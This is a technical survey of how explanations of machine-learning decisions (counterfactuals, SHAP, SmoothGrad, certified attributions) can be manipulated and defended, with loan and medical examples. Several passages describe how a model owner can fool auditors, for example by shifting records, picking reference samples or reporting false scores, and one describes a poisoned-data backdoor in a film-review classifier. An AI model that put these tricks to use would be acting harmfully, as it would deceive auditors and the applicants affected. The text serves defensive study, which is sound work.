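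Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to behave like this for one group of people. An auditor who runs the search on the original records finds that both groups need changes of similar size to get a better outcome. But if the owner first adds a small, fixed shift to the favoured group's records, the search finds much smaller changes for its members. In one loan example, shifting a man's age by half a year was enough to do this.

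They tested four search methods on German Credit, where the favoured group was men, and on Communities and Crime, where it was communities that were not predominantly black. The table gives average recourse costs, measured from the original records. The last column is for networks trained normally.

| Data and search | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift | Favoured group, ordinary network |
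|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 19.11 |
| Crime, sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 27.33 |
| Crime, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 19.21 |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 11.90 |
| Loans, Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 3.89 |
| Loans, sparse Wachter | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 11.10 |
| Loans, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 17.25 |
| Loans, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 54.26 |

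The shift cut the cost of recourse for the favoured group by a factor of between 1.8 and 20, but this doesn't always mean that its members did better than they would have with an ordinary network. In the crime data with DiCE, for example, the shift cut their cost from 42.63 to 9.57, but the ordinary network's cost was already 11.90. Much of the apparent advantage arose because the manipulated network raised the cost for records without the shift. The disguise was also imperfect. For loans with prototypes, the paper reports a gap of 0.06 between the groups, but the averages it gives differ by 3.47.

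In the fuller paper by Slack and colleagues, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 77.9% in the worst case on the crime data, and from 71.1% to 69.0% on the loan data. Two of the manipulated loan networks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Slack and colleagues nevertheless say the manipulation caused no loss of accuracy, and their shorter paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), puts all the crime networks within 1% of the ordinary one. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would probably not notice the manipulation. Checking plausibility wouldn't help either, because the counterfactuals found after the shift were the least likely to be outliers.

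Whether model robustness would have prevented this depends on what the shift does. The training also pushes the shifted record towards approval. If the model approves it, the person's margin is no larger than the shift, so a model that is robust within that distance rules out the manipulation. But a shift can also work by sending the search to a different minimum, as in the example with one feature. The shift there is 0.02 and the margin is 0.11, so a model can be robust within 0.1 and still allow the manipulation. A larger margin limits the benefit, since nobody's recourse can require a change smaller than the margin. If the model refused everyone from −1 to 3, the easier route would require a change of 1.01 instead of 0.11, which is still about a third of what the other route requires.

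An exact search would find the nearby counterfactual from either starting point, so the manipulation relies on a weakness in the search as well as on the shape of the model.

### Three mitigations and their price

Slack and colleagues tried starting the search somewhere other than the person's record. The table shows the results for Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data.

| Start of the search | Cost reduction from the shift | Accuracy of the manipulated network |
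|---|---|---|
| The person's record | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Average of the favourably classified records | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| Random point | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| The person's record plus noise | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Adding noise to the search almost removed the advantage. This defence lowers the accuracy of the manipulator's model, which Slack and colleagues describe as a drawback, but it does not make an honest lender's model less accurate. The drawback for an honest lender is that explanations become less stable, because the same applicant may get different advice each time she asks.

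The results on the loan data are harder to trust because some of the reported cost reductions, which range from 0.7 to 1.7 times, don't match the costs listed with them. For DiCE with a random start, the shift lowered the average cost from 36.53 to 3.00, a factor of about 12, but the reported reduction is 1.7 times.

Another mitigation is to let the search change fewer features. When Slack and colleagues cut the number from 99 to 59 on the crime data, the manipulated networks could no longer provide recourse through small changes, and accuracy hardly changed. However, this puts the people who receive the explanations at a disadvantage, because removing features can only increase the smallest change they need to make for a different outcome, and may leave some with no recourse.

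The last mitigation is to use a simpler model. With a quarter of the parameters, the network gave the favoured group a much smaller advantage, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Honest lenders who used the smaller model would lose that accuracy too. The paper's evidence on model size is also unclear. According to a figure caption, smaller models hide bias better, which is the opposite of what the text reports.

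All of this assumes the manipulator knows which search method the auditor will use. An auditor could keep the method secret, although Slack and colleagues note that public agencies often publish their tests. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a network trained to fool one search would also fool another.

### Attacks on current explainers

Attacks on attributions now need less access to the model. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) used only a network's predictions and explanations, and altered each photograph in a single step by blending in faint traces of another. This changed three kinds of attribution much more than random noise did, while barely affecting the network's confidence. Part of the difference from noise may be because the altered photographs differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did. A vision transformer was more vulnerable than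 a convolutional network, an older type.

An attacker may instead want to change the decision and keep the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) tested this on data such as heart recordings. On one dataset, an ordinary attack produced the intended wrong label in 84.6% of cases, but the explanations matched the attacker's target poorly, scoring 0.258. An attack that also controlled the explanation succeeded in 84.8% of cases and scored 0.845. A normal-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a decision is sound. Model robustness would help directly here, because the attack fails if the decision can't change.

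Robustness doesn't protect against someone who alters a model's outputs after the model has produced them. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) consider an attacker who controls how scores are reported and reassigns some of them between men and women. On records of 520 patients tested for diabetes, this reduced SHAP's attribution to gender to almost zero. In one setting, it also nearly closed a gap of 0.47 between the groups' rates of positive predictions. But on German Credit, the gap grew in five of the six settings, so the method doesn't reliably make a model look fair. The attacker deceives an auditor by showing them different scores from those used to decide real cases. If a lender also used the reassigned scores for its decisions, the low attribution to gender would be at least partly accurate.

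A model's owner can also manipulate the data used to compute an explanation. SHAP compares each applicant with a reference sample. If the lender picks a sample with average income 2 and average savings 1, SHAP assigns the refused applicant −3 for income and 0 for savings, although the model gives savings the larger weight. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that choose such samples so that they still resemble the full data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on such choices, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them. If the lender disclosed its sample, an auditor could recompute the attribution with a different one, but the applicant would still need someone to do this for her.

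In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek matched published attacks with published defences and found several attacks with no clear defence. These include poisoned training data and backdoors, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers a false explanation. In one example, a sticker added to a photograph of an otter left the label unchanged but replaced the explanation. In a study the survey describes, manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 participants, who were judging whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

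## Whether smoothing and certificates can protect feature attributions

Attacks on feature attributions often exploit a gradient that changes direction sharply between two almost identical inputs. Averaging the gradient over many nearby inputs limits how fast it can change direction, and can also allow a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within a stated radius alters a stated property of the explanation. But averaging changes what the attribution describes, and a model's owner can mislead people without changing any input.

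### How averaging limits change

In symbols, the explanation that SmoothGrad gives is

g(x) = average of ∇f(x + z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the model's score f, and z is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. If the gradient is never longer than M, then for any two inputs x and x′

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (M/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where √(2/π) is about 0.80. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall in almost the same places, so their averages can't differ much. More noise means more overlap and a slower change.

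For example, the one-feature score f(x) = |x| has a gradient of −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so moving from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the gradient by 2. The smoothed gradient is the share of noisy copies to the right of 0 minus the share to the left. With σ = 0.1, it goes from −0.08 to 0.08, a change of 0.16, which is the most the formula allows. With σ = 1, the change is only 0.016. At 0, the smoothed gradient is 0 and gives no direction, a limitation that some continuous explanations can't avoid.

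*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit as M/(2σ) per unit of distance. That is too small, since it would allow a change of only 0.10 in this example. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves a different limit, 2F/σ², where F is the largest absolute value the score can take. This limit applies even when the gradient is unbounded.

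Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME give the same explanation on average if they use the same noise. This version fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs at noisy copies of the input. Someone who can only query a model can therefore get the same protection as someone who can compute its gradients. However, these results describe an average over infinitely many copies. With a few hundred, two runs on the same input give slightly different explanations, and in their experiments the LIME variant needed more copies than SmoothGrad to produce stable explanations.

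### A smoothed model or a blurred question

The average of the gradients is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the original model's score averaged over the noise. A critic can therefore object that SmoothGrad explains the smoothed model instead of the one in use. For f(x) = |x|, the true gradient at 0.1 is 1, but the smoothed gradient is 0.68 with σ = 0.1 and 0.08 with σ = 1.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove that the gap between the smoothed and original gradients is at most proportional to the noise level σ, and in their image experiments the gap grew with σ. Smoothing also made attributions more similar across networks trained on different data. Ye and Farnia suggest that a developer looking for the cause of one error needs the original gradient, while a scientist using a network to learn about a disease needs the stable one. Their results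 don't cover attacks, because they keep the input fixed and vary only the training.

Smoothing can also make an attribution more accurate. In the loan model with a ripple added to its score, the gradient at (1, 1) gave savings a weight of 9 instead of 4. If the applicant saves 0.1 more, that gradient predicts that her score will rise by 0.90, but it actually rises by about 0.40. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 brings the weight to within 0.00002 of 4, so the predicted rise is almost exactly right. Smoothing also removes the attack, since the weight no longer depends on where in the ripple she is.

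The two results are compatible because "faithful" means something different in each. Ye and Farnia compare the smoothed gradient with the gradient at a single point. In the loan example, the comparison is with what happens after a change of realistic size, which is probably what an applicant wants to know. Smoothing replaces the gradient at her exact point with an average over nearby points, but that average may be more useful to her if σ is no larger than the changes she cares about.

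### Why stability needs a companion measure

An explainer is most stable when it gives everyone the same numbers, whatever the model does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that designing an explainer only for stability would lead to this result. For the plain loan model, the constant attributions (3, 4) and (0, 0) are both perfectly stable, but only (3, 4) is correct.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore pair stability with a measure they call infidelity:

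average over changes I of [ I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Φ is the attribution, I·Φ is the change in the score that it predicts when the input changes by I, and the remaining term is the actual change. For the loan model, the attribution (3, 4) has an infidelity of 0, while (0, 0) predicts no change, so its error is the whole change in the score. Infidelity depends on which input changes the evaluator averages over.

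On handwritten digits, smoothing cut the largest change in the gradient under small disturbances from 0.86 to 0.23, and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, using the gradient multiplied by the input, the largest change fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. Yeh and colleagues conclude that moderate smoothing need not sacrifice faithfulness. In their test with 16 people, however, smoothing did little to help participants judge whether a network relied on a picture or on its caption. They answered correctly 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed gradient, which is what guessing would give. An attribution designed to minimise infidelity for this comparison raised accuracy to 88%.

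### Whose instability a test measures

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability tests often count the network's own instability against the explainer. In one example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 was added to 1,000 copies of a small photograph, and the network classified only about 25 of them correctly. If the network classifies the copies as different objects, its explanations should differ too.

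They propose that an input x̃ is similar to x only if it passes two tests:

‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ and |F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ δ

F is the network's raw score for the class it predicted for x, and ρ and δ are limits that the evaluator sets. Output similarity-based robustness is the average distance between the attribution of x and the attributions of similar inputs. Finding these inputs requires training a separate image generator for each image tested, which takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

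They then compared well-trained and badly trained networks for digits, small photographs and X-rays. The two photograph networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks, but an older measure did not. On the older measure, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, came last on the good photograph network and fourth on the bad one. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by the new measure but the least faithful.

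A consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because a constant explanation would rank first on every network. The measure, as defined, also depends on scale, so dividing an attribution by ten makes it look ten times as stable. The generator is also in doubt, because its penalty, as printed, disappears only once the score has fallen by at least δ. The definition requires the reverse, although the images shown do stay within the limit.

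Requiring similar outputs also does not separate the explainer's faults from the model's. The two neighbouring applicants in the rippled loan model have the same score, so they count as similar under the new definition, and the measure counts the ripple as a fault of the gradient even though it comes from the model. Separating the two helps a developer choose between explainers, but an applicant whose explanation has reversed has a problem whichever is at fault.

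### Training smoother models

If the instability comes from the model, a developer can change the model. Curvature limits how fast the gradient can change, so several groups between 2019 and 2022 added training penalties on curvature or unstable attributions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) note in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that such defences work in tests but offer no guarantees.

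Later work smoothed the kinks in the network itself. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU, the function that causes the kinks in many image networks. They measured how grainy each attribution was and used the difference from the plain gradient's graininess to estimate the "explanation gap", the distance between an explanation and the model it is supposed to describe.

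| Attribution (ten ImageNet classes) | Graininess, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Graininess, rounded | Gap, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The rounded network's plain gradient was smoother than any attribution produced for the ReLU network by SmoothGrad or by Grad-CAM, which uses a network's late layers. The plain gradient has no gap because it is the gradient of the model in use. The gap is a crude estimate, since two attributions can be equally grainy but highlight different objects. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair, so the results don't show whether rounding lowers the best accuracy a network can reach. They also didn't test attacks.

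### Certificates for single pixels

Tests show only that an explainer resisted the attacks tried, whereas a certificate covers every change within its radius, but only for one specified property. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) guarantees a minimum similarity between the attributions of the original and altered images. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) instead guarantees that revealing a limited number of features beyond those the explanation selected won't change the classifier's decision. Suppose the two leading classes have confidences of 0.8 and 0.2, and revealing one feature changes each confidence by at most 0.125. The radius is then (0.8 − 0.2)/(2 × 0.125) = 2.4, so revealing any two more features can't change the decision.

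Anani and colleagues object that a single similarity figure for a whole image doesn't tell a doctor which pixels to rely on. Their method certifies pixels one by one and works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution and label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
2. Repeat this on 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
3. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would get a 1 in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and as unimportant if it would get a 0 that often.
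4. Abstain on every other pixel.

The threshold determines the radius. If a pixel gets a 1 in a share p of noisy copies, moving the image by a distance r can reduce that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.15, a share above 0.75 therefore stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10 in l2 distance.

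Within this radius, a share of 0.76 could fall to about 0.52, and the method would then abstain. It can't certify the opposite label, apart from the 0.1% risk of error that the statistical test allows. Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified label stays the same within this radius is therefore slightly too strong.

The experiments covered 12 attribution methods, five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. When the methods computed attributions directly on the pixels, most gradient-based ones had close to 0% of pixels certified. The exceptions were RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Nearly all methods had more certified pixels when they used the network's last layer, which gives a coarser picture.

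Plain gradients at that last layer show why certificates should be checked against a second measure. On some networks they formed an almost constant grid, so they certified better than any other method. But when Anani and colleagues put four photographs of different classes side by side, these gradients located the right one no better than chance. RISE and LRP located it almost perfectly when K was 10%. Deleting the pixels that RISE and LRP had certified as important also reduced the classifier's confidence fastest.

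The protection requires a lot of computation. RISE uses 6,000 masks for each attribution, so 100 noisy copies of one image require about 600,000 runs of the classifier. A stricter threshold needs still more copies. At 95%, no method certified anything, and none could have with 100 copies, because when the true share of agreeing copies is 95%, all 100 agree by chance 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted 0.1%.

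The radius is also tiny. An image in these tests has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a distance of 0.10 is enough to change about 650 of them by one step each. Changing all of them by one step, which nobody would see, is a distance of about 1.5. Many invisible attacks therefore fall outside even the largest radius in the experiments, which was 0.22.

### Voting over random subsets

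Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, defend against the opposite attack, which changes the decision and keeps the explanation looking normal. Their method works only for models that decide by voting. Such a model takes many random subsets of k of the input's d features, hides the other features, and asks a base model to label each subset. The label with the most votes wins. A feature's importance is

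(1/d) × the share of subsets containing the feature that vote for the winning label

Suppose there are five features and the model takes a vote over all ten pairs. The base model votes to refuse whenever it sees feature 1 or 2, which happens in seven pairs. Features 1 and 2 each get an importance of 1/5, or 0.2, because the base model votes to refuse on every pair that contains them. The other features get 0.1 each because it votes to refuse on half of their pairs. The values add up to 0.7, the share of votes for refusal, and they always rank features in the same order as Shapley values for the vote. The votes already exist once the model has decided, so the explanation takes only about 0.02 seconds more.

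An attacker now changes T features, and so changes the winning label. The certified detection size is the number of changed features guaranteed to be among the e most important ones in the new explanation. If T is 5 and the size is 4, the attacker can hide at most one of the five. The proof compares how much importance the changed and unchanged features gain. Only subsets with a changed feature can switch their votes, so if the old label led by a share Δ, the changed features' total importance for the new label should rise by at least Δ/(2k). An unchanged feature gains only from subsets it shares with a changed one, which are rare when subsets are small. If the changed features gain enough, they can't all stay below the unchanged ones.

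| Images | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed share found, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

Each feature here is a square patch of the image. The model took as input 10,000 random subsets, each with 5% of the patches, and the explanation listed the top 5% of patches.

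However, the proof has a gap. Suppose the old label has 50% of the votes, the runner-up 40% and a third label 10%. If the attacker moves 11 points from the old label to the third, the runner-up wins without gaining a vote, so the changed features need not become more important for it. These datasets have 10 or 100 classes, so the figures in the table depend on a step that can fail. With two classes, the step holds if the attacker changes only one feature. An attacker who changes several can offset part of the rise in their importance by making subsets that contain two changed features vote for the old label. A corrected proof would probably guarantee less.

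The measured results don't depend on the proof. Wang and Jia planted a backdoor in a film-review classifier by poisoning its training data, then inserted three trigger words into each test review. The attack succeeded 92% of the time despite the vote, but the five most important words included 89% of the triggers on average. The figure for Shapley values was 49%, though they were at a disadvantage because they explained the base model instead of the vote.

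Smaller subsets make changed features easier to detect but give the base model less information. The voting model got 72% of CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with 96% for the ordinary network that Augustin and colleagues trained. Readers also can't tell from the list whether an attack has taken place, since every input has a top 5%.

### What the model's owner can still do

Both methods treat the model as fixed. Anani and colleagues say they consider only changes to the input, not manipulated models, backdoors or poisoned data. Their certificate doesn't cover attacks that change the decision, and EnsembleSHAP's doesn't cover attacks that change only the explanation.

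A model's owner can get a misleading explanation certified. Suppose the lender again hides the role of income by switching to the score 7b − 10, which leaves every real decision unchanged. The gradient is then (0, 7) everywhere, so adding noise to the input doesn't change it. Its ranking of the two features would therefore be certified as stable at any radius. The attribution is also faithful to the new model, so measuring infidelity wouldn't reveal the switch.

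Smoothing may even give a model's owner a way to manipulate explanations, because it depends on how the model treats noisy inputs. Since SmoothGrad matches a version of LIME on average, the trick that fooled LIME should also work against SmoothGrad if the noise is large enough for the model to detect. EnsembleSHAP is harder to fool in this way because it explains a decision using the same votes that produced it. But an owner could still report false votes, or show an auditor a voting model that it doesn't use for real applicants. A refused applicant who receives a certificate would still have to trust the lender that it applies to the model used in her case.

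## Whether exact and worst-case search can protect counterfactuals

A stable explanation is little help to someone refused a loan if it recommends a larger change than necessary, or if the change no longer works by the time she has made it. An exact solver can prove that a counterfactual is the closest one, at least for small models. Related methods can guarantee that a counterfactual will still work if she slightly misses her target or the lender slightly changes its model, but she has to make a larger change.

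### Searches that prove their answer

Gradient searches can propose a much larger change than necessary or miss a counterfactual that exists, as Vidal and Ferry note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). An exact solver divides the possible inputs into regions and calculates, for each region, a lower limit on the distance to any approved input. It discards a region when this limit exceeds the distance to the closest counterfactual found so far. When no regions are left, it has proved that no closer counterfactual exists.

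An exact solver's answer doesn't depend on a starting point, so nobody can steer the solver into a poor local minimum the way Slack and colleagues steered gradient searches. In the earlier example with one feature, the solver returns −0.1 whether or not the lender shifts the record first.

More generally, shifting a record can't change its distance to the nearest counterfactual by more than the size of the shift, provided every feature can change. If a lender hides nearby counterfactuals for a favoured group behind a small shift, an exact search on the unshifted records will also find them, and an auditor will see the gap between the groups.

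One way to write the search is as a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the loan model, the solver minimises |a − 1| + |b − 1| subject to 3a + 4b ≥ 10, and returns (1, 1.75). Neural networks need extra variables. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. For each unit, the program adds a variable q that must be 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

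y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ s + M(1 − q), y ≤ Mq

where M is a constant larger than the size of any value s can take. If q is 1, these constraints force y to equal s, and if q is 0, they force it to be 0. Further constraints can enforce actionability.

MACE, a 2020 method that Vidal and Ferry describe, instead uses a satisfiability solver to check whether the model approves any record within a given distance, then halves the search range and repeats the check. For the refused applicant under the l1 norm, the answer is yes within 1, no within 0.5, yes within 0.75 and no within 0.625. The search continues until it is as close to 0.75 as the user wants. Each "no" also proves that the model is robust at her record within that distance.

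Exact search is difficult because a network's units can be on or off in so many combinations. A network with 40 units has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, and Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. But the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

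On small networks, exact search can even be faster than gradient search. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, using networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units each. For 20 people, the exact search took between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds, while the gradient search took between 25 and 29 seconds. The exact counterfactuals also required changes 26% to 51% smaller. These networks are tiny, though, so the timings are weak evidence about large image classifiers.

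An exact solver can prove that a counterfactual is the closest one, but the closest one may not be useful. If a lender's model approves applicants who claim to own pets, the solver will reliably find that loophole. The lender also still chooses the distance measure and which features may change.

### Sets of features that secure or overturn a decision

Solvers can also prove which features are enough to determine a decision. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used this to connect explanations with counterexamples. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a decision, whatever values the other features take, and a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

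Every explanation of a decision provably contradicts every counterexample to it on at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could match both, and the model would have to give it two decisions. For example, one model predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. It always answers "yes" if the restaurant has some customers and the estimated wait is no more than an hour, and always answers "no" if the wait is longer. The first condition explains a "yes" and the second is a counterexample to it, and they contradict each other on the length of the wait.

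A version for a single input followed in 2020. A set of features secures a decision if the decision can't change while those features keep their current values. A set can overturn the decision if changing only those features can produce a different one. Every minimal set that secures a decision shares at least one feature with every minimal set that can overturn it. If two such sets shared no features, changing the second set could overturn the decision while the first set kept its values, which contradicts the definition of securing a decision.

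Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who answers yes to at least two. One applicant answers yes to all three. Any two of her answers secure the approval, but no single answer does, because the other two could both be no. Changing one answer still leaves her with enough yes-answers, but changing any two overturns the approval. The minimal sets of answers that secure the approval are therefore the same as the minimal sets that overturn it when changed: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Any two of these pairs share a question.

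A second applicant answers yes, yes and no. His first two answers together are enough for approval, but changing either one alone overturns it, so his approval is less robust than hers.

The duality links robustness and explanation exactly when distance is the number of changed features. If a model has n features, and overturning a decision requires changing at least r of them, then fixing any n − r + 1 features secures the decision, because only r − 1 are left to change. A minimal securing set can therefore have at most n − r + 1 features, so a more robust decision has a lower limit on the length of its explanation. The limit is 2 for the first applicant, and every explanation she could receive has two answers. The limit is 3 for the second applicant, but his only explanation also has two answers.

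The duality also limits what a lender can hide. If changing an applicant's race alone can overturn a decision, every set that secures the decision must include race. If race matters only in combination with other features, the lender can choose a securing set that omits it. For example, if the third question were about race, the lender could truthfully tell the first applicant that her first two answers secured her approval. A feature that appears in no minimal securing set appears in no minimal overturning set either, but showing that a feature appears in none requires the complete list of minimal securing sets. With 21 questions and the same majority rule, the list for someone who answers yes to everything has 352,716 entries.

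Ignatiev and colleagues tested their theorem on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. They made every pixel black or white and allowed only a chosen patch to vary. In an image of a 5, keeping any one of the patch's 20 pixels unchanged was enough to guarantee the answer 5. As the duality requires, the only counterexample involved all 20, and making them all white changed the answer to 6. The result illustrates the theorem well, but the researchers chose the patch deliberately, and their algorithm has to solve NP-hard problems repeatedly.

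Explanations made of sets of features also ignore the size of a change. If income and savings can take any value, a large enough increase in either overturns the refusal at (1, 1), so the refusal is guaranteed only when both are fixed. That explanation is useless, and it would be the same whether the applicant's margin were 0.6 or 6. Ignatiev and colleagues account for distance in a further theorem, where they find the nearest input that matches a counterexample. They call this input an adversarial example whether or not the model misclassifies it, so in Freiesleben's terms the theorem is about counterfactuals.

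### Counterfactuals that survive imperfect execution

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prove that the closest counterfactual fails after any setback that undoes part of the recommended change. If the person still got the decision she wanted after the setback, the point she reached would be an even closer counterfactual, which is impossible.

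A worst-case search therefore requires the model to approve every point in an uncertainty set around the counterfactual. If the applicant might miss her target by up to 0.1 in l2 distance, her score could be 0.5 lower than planned, so she needs to aim for at least 0.5. The nearest point with that score is (1.42, 1.56), which is 0.7 from her original record instead of 0.6. The same margin covers an error of up to 0.1 in that record if she makes exactly the recommended change. Jiang and colleagues note that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2022) handle imperfect execution in a causal setting, where raising one feature, such as income, may also raise another.

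Virgolin and Fracaros use a box as the uncertainty set, with a separate limit for each feature and direction. For example, savings may end up 10% lower than planned, and court delays may make a prisoner up to two years older. They treat the features a person should change separately from those she should keep the same.

If a person suffers a setback in a feature she is changing, she can make up for it by continuing in the same direction. The search adds the largest possible setback to the cost of each counterfactual and picks the lowest total. In a medical example, treating a vitamin deficiency has a cost of 3 and treating blood pressure has a cost of 4, but the largest possible setbacks are 2.5 and 1. The totals are 5.5 and 5, so treating blood pressure is the better choice.

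A change in the other features may be impossible to undo. If inflation rises, for instance, an applicant can't lower it. In the loan model, the two kinds of error add up. If the applicant plans to increase only her savings and might fall 0.1 short, she has to aim for an increase of 0.85 instead of 0.75. If her income might also fall by 0.1, she has to aim for 0.925.

When a model's shape is unknown, nobody can check every point in the box, so Virgolin and Fracaros test 64 random changes to the features that should stay the same, and give no guarantee for these features. If the model approves all 64 points, we can be 95% confident only that it would approve at least about 95% of such changes.

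Virgolin and Fracaros compared counterfactuals from an ordinary search with those from a search that accounted for possible setbacks, using five datasets. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the two searches returned nearly the same counterfactual for 84% of cases in the house-price data but only 4% in the income data. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because the search algorithm is partly random. They also found that people with robust counterfactuals needed much less extra effort to recover from a setback.

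### Counterfactuals that survive a changed model

The interval method of Jiang and colleagues protects against changes to the model. Its uncertainty set contains every model whose weights and constants are each within δ of their original values. The method represents these ranges as intervals and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the lowest score that any model in the set could give the counterfactual. If that score still leads to approval, the counterfactual is guaranteed to work for every model in the set.

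In the loan model with δ = 0.1, the worst-case score is 2.9a + 3.9b − 10.1. The ordinary counterfactual, (1, 1.75), scores −0.375 and fails. To be safe, the applicant has to increase her savings by about 0.85, which is 13% more than the ordinary counterfactual requires.

Jiang and colleagues tried two values of δ for each dataset. They set the smaller one just high enough for all counterfactuals in a validation sample to survive actual retraining. They set the larger one to how much the most-changed weight typically moved when they updated a network with a tenth of the new data. For each value, they repeatedly moved the exact counterfactual further from the original input until it passed the test. The table gives the average l1 distance from the original input and the time taken for 20 people.

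| Dataset | Closest counterfactuals that survived retraining | Cost, closest | Cost, smaller δ | Cost, larger δ | Time, closest | Time, larger δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48.5% | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.9 s | 37.5 s |
| COMPAS | 25.6% | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.3 s | 9.2 s |
| Give Me Some Credit | 63.3% | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.2 s | 2.8 s |
| HELOC | 22.0% | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 1.2 s | 19.4 s |

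With the smaller δ, at least 99.8% of counterfactuals remained valid after retraining on every dataset, but people had to change 1.4 to 2.3 times as much. With the larger δ, they had to change 2 to 5.7 times as much, and the counterfactuals also became less plausible. A second method avoids much of this loss of plausibility by choosing the nearest training example that passes the test. It required larger changes on three of the four datasets and took up to 11 minutes to generate counterfactuals for 20 people.

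The choice of search mattered here too. On Adult with the larger δ, none of the counterfactuals from a gradient search met the guarantee, while all from the exact search did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gradient search got stuck in local optima.

### Why exact checking is hard, and a substitute

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that deciding whether at least one such change to a neural network makes a counterfactual fail is NP-complete. A computer can easily confirm that a given changed model rejects the counterfactual by running the model once, but finding such a model is hard.

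To show this, Marzari and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They turn the list into a network in which some adjustable weights stand for the true and false values. The network's decision can flip only if these weights encode a solution. A fast method for checking every counterfactual would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Some networks can still be quick to check, as the times in the table show.

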